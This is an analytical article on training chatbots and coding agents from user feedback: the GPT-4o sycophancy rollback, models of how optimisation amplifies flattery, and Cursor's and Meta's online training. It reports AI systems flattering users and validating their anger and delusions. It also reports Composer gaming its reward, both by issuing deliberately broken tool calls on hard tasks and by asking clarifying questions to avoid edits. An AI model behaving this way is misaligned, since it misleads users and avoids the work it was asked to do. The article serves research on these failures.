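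Accuracy on mathematics problems rose to 79.6%, from 74.1% with ordinary policy-gradient training. The coding score rose from 48.9 to 51.1, and the writing score from 17.9 to 19.1. Removing the prediction training lowered the score in all three areas. It also made users write about 8% more replies in coding and 21% more in writing.

The same ability to predict replies would help a manipulative chatbot. But here the assistant got no reward for satisfying the user with a wrong answer, because the reward came from the task score. The simulated user also had reference information about the task, so a dissatisfied reply usually pointed to a real fault in the draft. In the booking setting of Williams and colleagues, the reward was the user's rating, and the user couldn't see the error. An assistant that revised its drafts there until it predicted satisfaction would have removed any mention of the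 failed booking.

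## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the evidence on flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published the week of the withdrawal, and gave more detail about the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

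### The release and the rollback

OpenAI trains new versions of its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the reply. For this update, staff combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

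Before release, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

According to the technology news site The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, one version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone objected that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so the two accounts conflict on how clear the warning was.

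The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

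OpenAI knew these events from its own records, but it inferred their cause. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment. Neither post reports training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, which would be the most direct check. OpenAI also doesn't say in either post how much weight the new signal had or how much more sycophantic the model became. It's unclear how new the use of thumbs data was, since the first post describes it as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models.

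Users didn't have to change for any of this to happen. The ratings used in training must have come from people talking to earlier versions, since the new version was fully available for only a few days. If these raters tended to approve of agreeable replies, the standard gradient already favoured more agreement. The A/B test, an outer loop, then favoured the same behaviour. The response term would have mattered only if OpenAI had kept the model deployed and trained its successor on ratings from users who had got used to it.

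### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A slight preference in the reward can produce a very common habit in the trained model. Suppose the usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a given prompt, the best policy is then

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z(\eta)},$$

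where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $Z(\eta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. If $f(y)$ measures any trait of a reply, such as how much it flatters, then differentiating its average gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[f] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[f\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r] = \text{Cov}_\eta(f, r).$$

The subtracted term comes from the derivative of $Z$. Stronger optimisation therefore makes a trait more common whenever replies with more of that trait tend to get higher rewards, even if nobody meant to reward it.

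For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between replies with the trait and replies without it, where $p$ is the share of replies with the trait. The standard update in the earlier flattery example depended on the same expression.

Suppose raters choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring reply $A$ to reply $B$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. A 55% preference then corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(55/45) \approx 0.20$, and each unit of $\eta$ multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 55/45. If 10% of the starting model's replies flatter and the raters' preference stays at 55%, the share of flattering replies rises to 23% at $\eta = 5$, 45% at $\eta = 10$ and 86% at $\eta = 20$.

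The same calculation shows how a new signal could undo an older signal's restraint on flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering replies 0.05 lower than candid ones, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.20 higher. Suppose also that the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, $\eta$ is 30, and 10% of the starting model's replies are flattering.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Reward difference in favour of flattery | Flattering replies after training |
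|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | 2% |
| 0.1 | −0.025 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.3 | +0.025 | 19% |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | 51% |

A weight of 0.1 already doubles the flattery produced by the primary signal alone, although candid answers still earn a higher total reward. These numbers are invented, but they make OpenAI's explanation plausible. Even a slight preference for flattery among users can increase it if the signal opposing it is also weak.

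Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to replies that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that light optimisation makes such agreement more common if agreeing replies earn more on average than correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation the average is not enough, because the exact change from the starting model is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[f] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}(f, e^{\eta r})}{Z(\eta)},$$

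and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. For example, suppose every correcting reply earns 1, while 95% of agreeing replies earn 0.8 and the other 5% earn 3. Agreeing replies earn only 0.91 on average, and at $\eta = 0.2$ their share falls slightly, from 10% to 9.9%. At $\eta = 2$ it rises to 27%, because training has found the few agreeing replies with very high scores. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have expected agreement to decline.

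Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favors correction. If they pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in 90% of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly still scores correction higher on average, because the average log-odds of picking the agreeing reply are negative. A few errors that raters strongly dislike can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

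Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. The change amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty is the 0.20 that flattery had gained. They did not train a model with this penalty, which requires a detector that recognises agreement with false beliefs. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse those beliefs in ways the detector misses.

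### How much the preference data favour agreement

The claim that human preferences cause sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. As Shapira and colleagues summarise the paper's finding, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

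Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models inherit this preference, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

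They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on questions where agreement earned a higher score, and less sycophantic on the others. The direction of the bias therefore varies by question, and a single average would hide that variation.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study Meta published in October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues object that much earlier work counts all agreement as sycophancy, although a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Their automated grader first classifies the user's claim as valid or invalid, then rates how far the reply agrees with it. On two sets of examples labeled by people, the grader matched the labels about 92% and 93% of the time.

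They applied the grader to three public collections of human preference judgements. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column covers only users' invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin | Margin for invalid moral claims |
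|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable replies weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. But a weak preference could still be harmful. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a larger majority than the 55% in the worked example. Some of those replies must have won because they were correct or better written, and the study didn't test what a model trained on these data would learn.

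The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena may matter for products like ChatGPT, because its visitors vote on replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they press the thumbs buttons. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce rewards that favor sycophancy more than independent raters' rewards do, because they often share the mistake in the prompt. The three datasets also differ in their instructions, participants and topics, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

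Bhattacharjee and colleagues did observe amplification in a separate experiment, in which a language model supplied the rewards. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that emphasised its opposite. The copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on the opposites, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions, so rewarding a pleasant-sounding value doesn't always produce sycophancy.

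Personal information had a larger effect, without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. OpenAI's update had also changed how ChatGPT used memory, and the company said memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The experiment makes that link more credible, but its profiles and questions were synthetic, so it doesn't measure how often real memories worsen sycophancy.

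### Whether people tire of flattery or come to want it

All these calculations treat the raters as fixed. The response term can restrain or promote flattery, depending on how their ratings change as flattery becomes more common.

Some users notice flattery and distrust it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. People described testing the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, asking the same question in different ways and comparing its answers with those of other models. Many found the praise irritating or stopped believing it, but users who were isolated or struggling with their mental health often sought affirmation and valued it. The posts can't show how many users notice flattery,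 because the forum attracts people with strong opinions and those who never notice it have no reason to write about it.

People can easily miss flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with little experience of machine learning debug models with two chatbots, one that validated their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students performed worse with the validating chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference, and on average they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. The 71% figure is imprecise with so few participants, but it suggests that agreement on technical questions is harder to detect than lavish praise, and people can't discount flattery that they mistake for a correct answer.

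In larger experiments, people preferred the sycophantic version. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies about 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

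The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that told people they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral version. Each participant also had only one conversation, so the experiments measure the reward for flattery within an episode but not how that reward changes over repeated conversations.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and this feeling grew faster. Other ratings, such as participants' mood after the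 conversations, stayed flat or fell slightly.

The response term in this trial would depend on why users press thumbs-up. The reward for flattery grew over the three weeks if they press it because they feel understood, but barely changed if they press it because the conversation put them in a good mood. Neither measure shows users becoming strongly averse to flattery, as they do in the example where flattery eventually earns no more than candour. However, the researchers paid participants to finish, so people who might otherwise have left in annoyance had a reason to stay.

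When asked where they would turn for advice, people who used the sycophantic chatbot also leaned less towards friends and family than people who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. These effects are small, but they are relevant to training because a person who finds other sources of advice less satisfying may return to the chatbot more often. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

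A reward based on return visits could therefore respond differently from one based on ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports four-week trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used chatbots that tried to form a relationship with them. People found these chatbots appealing at first, but the appeal declined while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. Seeking a relationship is different from flattery, but if flattery has similar effects, the response term could be negative for a thumbs signal and positive for return visits.

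In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. As with recommenders, a longer horizon would help if people tire of flattery, but it could also reward the chatbot for making them attached to it. In that case, OpenAI would need a measure of users' interests other than satisfaction or return visits. In the three-week trial, feeling understood by the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people feel more understood by others or improve their intellectual humility.

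### The demand for GPT-4o's return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored the model within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. These users wanted GPT-4o without the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

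Studies of the protest on social media also find both practical and emotional reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined a sample of 1,482 posts under the hashtag #Keep4o and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, while 13% described depending on it for work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours after the removal and found attachment more often, in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. These figures cover only people who posted about the change, so they don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users felt the same way.

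OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates its appeal among people who had a choice. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), and they had to switch away from the default to use GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

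OpenAI says that feedback from the protest nevertheless directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the company had restored a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o, and that it wanted 5% more daily users by the end of that year. The company's decisions thus acted as an outer loop through which people's response to one model influenced the design of its successors.

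This looks like the case in which users acquire a taste and the policy follows it, but there are other explanations. Some people may have wanted a warm chatbot before GPT-4o existed. Others may have disliked losing a familiar tool, whatever its personality. And if people who dislike flattery leave, the ratings in a company's logs would rise just as they would if users had learned to enjoy flattery.

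The trials so far lasted up to four weeks and kept each person with one style of chatbot. Separating these explanations would require a longer experiment with a different design. A company could give one group of users a model that flatters in 20% of its replies and another group one that flatters in 40%. After several months, it could show both groups the same flattering replies, compare their ratings, and check who had left. In the earlier example where users discount common praise, the 40% group would give these replies 0.12 less reward than the 20% group, and in the example where they acquire a taste for it, 0.08 more.

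## Cursor and Meta: models retrained on their users' behaviour

Cursor and Meta have described training on users' reactions in more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and it rewards those models when programmers accept and keep the suggested code. Meta tunes companion characters so that people talk to them more often and for longer. Both companies retrain repeatedly, so each new version learns from people who have got used to an earlier one.

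### Code suggestions in Cursor Tab

Tab is the part of Cursor's editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs more than 400 million times a day, whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, the rival product GitHub Copilot used a separate filter to hide low-scoring suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes using a policy gradient instead, so that the model itself stops producing bad suggestions.

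They illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

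The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

A policy-gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that produced the data. After each update, Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A developer could instead reuse old logs and multiply each example by

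$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old models assign to the logged suggestion. This corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the programmers. Fresh data correct for both.

A gradient computed on fresh data still omits the response term, so retraining more often gets the model to a performatively stable policy sooner but does not bring that policy closer to the optimal one.

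Suppose programmers tire of suggestions. Tab ranks its possible suggestions from best to worst and shows the top share $s$. An attentive programmer would accept the suggestion at position $x$ in the ranking with probability $0.75 - x$, and fatigue lowers every acceptance rate by $0.25s$. The standard gradient adds suggestions until the weakest one has a 25% chance of acceptance, which happens at $s = 0.4$. The average reward is

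$$J(s) = \int_0^s (0.5 - x - 0.25s)\,dx = 0.5s - 0.75s^2,$$

which is highest at $s = 1/3$, where the weakest suggestion has a 33% chance of acceptance. The reward there is about 4% higher than at the stable point. Cursor could reach it by raising the target from 25% to 33%, but it would first have to know how quickly people tire.

The speed of the reaction matters too. If programmers took a month to tire, Tab could go through about 360 two-hour updates first. Training would raise the share to 50%, the best level for people who aren't tired yet, and then lower it to 40% as the acceptance rate dropped.

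Google has studied this kind of reaction in users of its search engine. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe experiments on "ads blindness" and "sightedness", in which users become less or more inclined to interact with ads. Jackson and colleagues report no such measurement for Tab, whose users might react in the opposite way to ads blindness and accept suggestions more readily as they see more of them. If frequent suggestions taught programmers to press Tab without reading, more suggestions would raise the acceptance rate, and training that accounted for this reaction would favour encouraging the habit.

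### Composer's five-hour training cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a programmer's request. Cursor ran the main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 in simulated coding sessions, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). These sessions use the same tools as the real product but don't include the person who supervises the agent.

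In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that a model playing the user would introduce errors of its own. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real users' responses. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then releases the new checkpoint if evaluations show that nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

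Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, starting rates or test lengths, so it is hard to judge how reliable or important these changes are. Better edits would raise the figure for edits, but so would avoiding difficult ones, if the figure counts only the edits Composer made.

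### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During real-time training, Composer learned to avoid difficult work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward for discarded examples.

It may seem odd that training could reinforce behaviour that it ignored. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on some task. An attempt then earns −0.6 on average. If Composer attempts the task with probability $p$ and otherwise makes a broken call, the average update to a logistic policy like the one in the flattery example is

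$$p(1-p)(-0.6).$$

Attempts become less likely, so broken calls become more likely, even though no update uses a broken call. The result is the same as if each broken call had earned zero. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, attempting the task is the better choice because it earns −0.6.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to discourage them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

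Jackson and colleagues don't specify what was wrong with the reward, but one that scored each edit against the average edit and treated questions as neutral would produce this pattern. If the edits' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those with a chance below 50% score worse than average, so the model replaces them with questions. The remaining edits succeed 75% of the time on average, so the model next replaces those below 75%, and each round halves the number of edits.

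Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, which works as intended because nobody asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for something, so doing nothing fails the user, and the reward didn't account for that. In both exploits, Composer got a higher reward by avoiding a judgement, without having to change anyone's mind.

Changes in users' behaviour could still increase Composer's reward. An edit may stay in the codebase because it is good or because the programmer didn't check it. If programmers come to trust Composer and review its work less carefully, more of its bad edits will stay, and the next checkpoint will learn from data in which bad edits look acceptable. The gradient doesn't reward Composer for building this trust over many sessions, but each retraining reinforces bad edits that stayed because programmers already trusted it.

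Users whose reactions supply the reward may also differ from other users. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. With the setting off, it may use their code, prompts and actions, according to a summary of the policy by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. If companies with strict security rules tend to turn on Privacy Mode, for example, Composer will learn less from programmers who review code carefully.

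It's unclear whether Cursor still trains this way. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX's AI division to speed up its model training, and in August it became part of SpaceX. Its announcements of two models from this partnership, *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, describe reinforcement learning on long tasks but don't mention live users' reactions.

### Meta's companion characters

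Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the Llama 3.1-based model behind these characters. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages, averaged over all users in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

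Nobody can compute how a change in the model's parameters would change these figures, so Meta trains on substitutes. The main one is a preference model, a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply.

Meta also trained user-signal models to predict what real users do after a reply. It tried predicting emoji reactions and written feedback, among other signals, but ended up using only the chance that the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and the chance of a thumbs-up.

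These signals were misleading. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite fault. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT.

Meta concluded that the user-signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, so it uses them only to help rank candidate replies when it builds a set of good examples for the model to imitate. This still favours replies that users are likely to reward, but it limits how far training can exploit errors in the signal.

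Meta's reinforcement learning works on one reply at a time. The model writes several possible next replies to a fixed excerpt from a real conversation, and training makes a reply more likely if the preference model scores it above the group's average. No reward depends on the user's next message or on whether the user comes back the next day. The gradient can still favour flattery if annotators find it engaging, but it cannot reward a reply for making someone more attached over the following days.

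The starting state includes everything before the final reply, so it contains text written by earlier versions of the model and habits that users picked up from those versions. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of the conversation so far. Meta now cleans up the conversations before training on them.

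Old conversations are also worse training data. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on recent conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### The weekly tests and version 12

Before adopting a new version or a promising change to the training method, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The table gives the results for the eight versions after the launch, with approximate margins of error. The last two columns show how often the preference model favoured the new version's reply over the old one's, on conversations from ordinary users and on internal conversations from Meta's staff and contractors.

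| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Preferred, user traffic (%) | Preferred, internal traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.5 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.6 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.45 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
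| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 4.0 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight versions improved on both breadth and depth, and only four did so by more than the margin of error. Nie and colleagues write that seven improved on both, but version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 9 let users ask characters for images, and version 10 let characters send images unprompted.

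Version 12 had the highest score on user traffic but the worst result with actual users. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model, meaning that it had produced replies that scored well because of the reward model's errors. The low score on internal traffic supports this, since replies that were better in general should have scored well there too. The loss of depth only just exceeds the margin of error, but it is more convincing as a sign of a problem because versions 11 and 13 made large gains.

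Meta responded with a rule that the preference model should favour a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The table gives this rule little support. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%. The gap between the two scores distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. One failure is too few to establish either a high score or a wide gap as a warning sign.

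The reward model also goes out of date quickly. A version trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply about 73% of the time in its latest batch of written conversations, but only 56–58% of the time in the next three batches. With live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, no better than guessing. Meta therefore adds new comparisons and retrains it regularly. These figures don't separate the effect of new kinds of replies from that of changes in what annotators liked, although Meta tried to keep its annotation guidelines consistent.

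Repetition may be another reason why a high score doesn't always lead to engagement. A single "OMG" can make a reply livelier, but people may get tired of a character that uses it constantly. Its value in one reply depends on how often the model uses it elsewhere, and the standard gradient leaves out this dependence. Meta corrects for this by hand, asking annotators whether a reply follows a template that recurs across conversations and removing overused phrases from the training data. Removing these phrases cut their frequency in live conversations by 60%.

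Nie and colleagues link version 12's failure partly to heavy emoji use, but the evidence is unclear. They describe a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but their full results list emojis in about 16% of those versions' replies, down from 20% in version 10.

### What a week of engagement selects for

Training on single replies leaves out the habits that a model creates in its users, but the A/B tests include them. Each group of users spends a week with its own version, so any habits the version creates in that week affect the result. Selecting versions by these results is an outer loop that can favour changes in users even if no gradient step does, as with the copying step in simulated populations of learners and the A/B tests for GPT-4o.

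Suppose Meta tests two candidates. The first writes better replies and raises engagement by 2% from the first day onward. The second writes replies that are no better than before but make users a little more attached each day. Its engagement gain grows from zero on the first day to 1% on the second and 6% on the seventh, averaging 3% over the week. The first candidate would score higher under the preference model, but the second would win the A/B test.

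A few A/B tests of finished versions can't exploit such effects as thoroughly as a gradient can, because they only compare candidates Meta has already built. But Meta also uses A/B tests to choose training methods. For instance, it switched to a different policy-gradient loss after one test showed a 1.52% gain in breadth. A method chosen this way affects every later version, so a single test can have a lasting influence.

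Carroll and colleagues classify rewards based on users' ongoing engagement as approximately real-time reward, in which each moment is scored by the user's state of mind at that moment. Meta's A/B test is similar, with a one-week horizon. In the example of Bob and conspiracy theories, converting him became worthwhile after only three steps, so a week may be long enough for some kinds of influence to increase the reward.

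A week may still be too short to predict what happens later. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe two ways users' learning changes the result of an experiment at Microsoft. With novelty, people use a feature a lot because it is new and then lose interest, so a seven-day test overstates the lasting gain. The test understates the gain from primacy, where engagement grows over time. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) similarly warn in *Focus on the Long-Term* that short-term effects don't always predict the final effect once users have changed their behaviour.

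This makes Meta's results difficult to combine. Multiplying the eight changes gives a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but that total is right only if every one-week gain lasted. Nie and colleagues show that engagement grew strongly over the nine months after the launch, and they acknowledge that the model updates don't account for all of this growth.

Depth can also rise without anybody using the product more, which is a reason not to choose a version on depth alone. If 80 people send 5 messages each and 20 people send 50 each, the average is 14. If half of the light users stop, the average among those who remain rises to 20. The loss of light users probably doesn't explain the large gains in versions 11 and 13, because breadth, which counts everyone in the test, also rose.

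A developer can remove some of these incentives by training on logged sessions, as Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*. They use a policy gradient to train a shopping assistant from the Chinese retailer JD.com on sessions that ended in a purchase. The assistant ranks products, and its reward depends on where it ranks the one the customer bought. First place earns 1, second about 0.63 and third 0.5. Because the purchase has already happened, the assistant can't earn more by persuading the customer to buy something else.

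The logs still reflect the earlier assistant's influence on customers. If it persuaded them to buy expensive phones, the new assistant learns to put expensive phones first. If the company then releases the new assistant and trains the next one on the resulting purchases, the bias can persist or grow, even though no training step rewards persuasion.

### The case for learning from real use

Both companies have good reasons to learn from real users. Cursor has found that scores on public coding benchmarks are often only loosely related to how useful a model is. Meta has even less to go on, because a program can't check whether a conversation is good the way it can check the answer to a maths problem. Real users also react to problems that a developer didn't think to include in a simulation.

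Jackson and colleagues add that cheating is harder to hide in real use. A model that exploits the reward in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will notice. Each exploit then reveals a problem that Cursor can use to improve its training. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model.

Composer's clarifying questions show how that condition can fail. The reward encouraged the questions, so it didn't reveal the problem. Cursor found it by monitoring a separate figure, the share of responses with edits. Users can also judge only what they notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if someone discovers a security flaw six months later, the edit has already counted as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative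 as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result.

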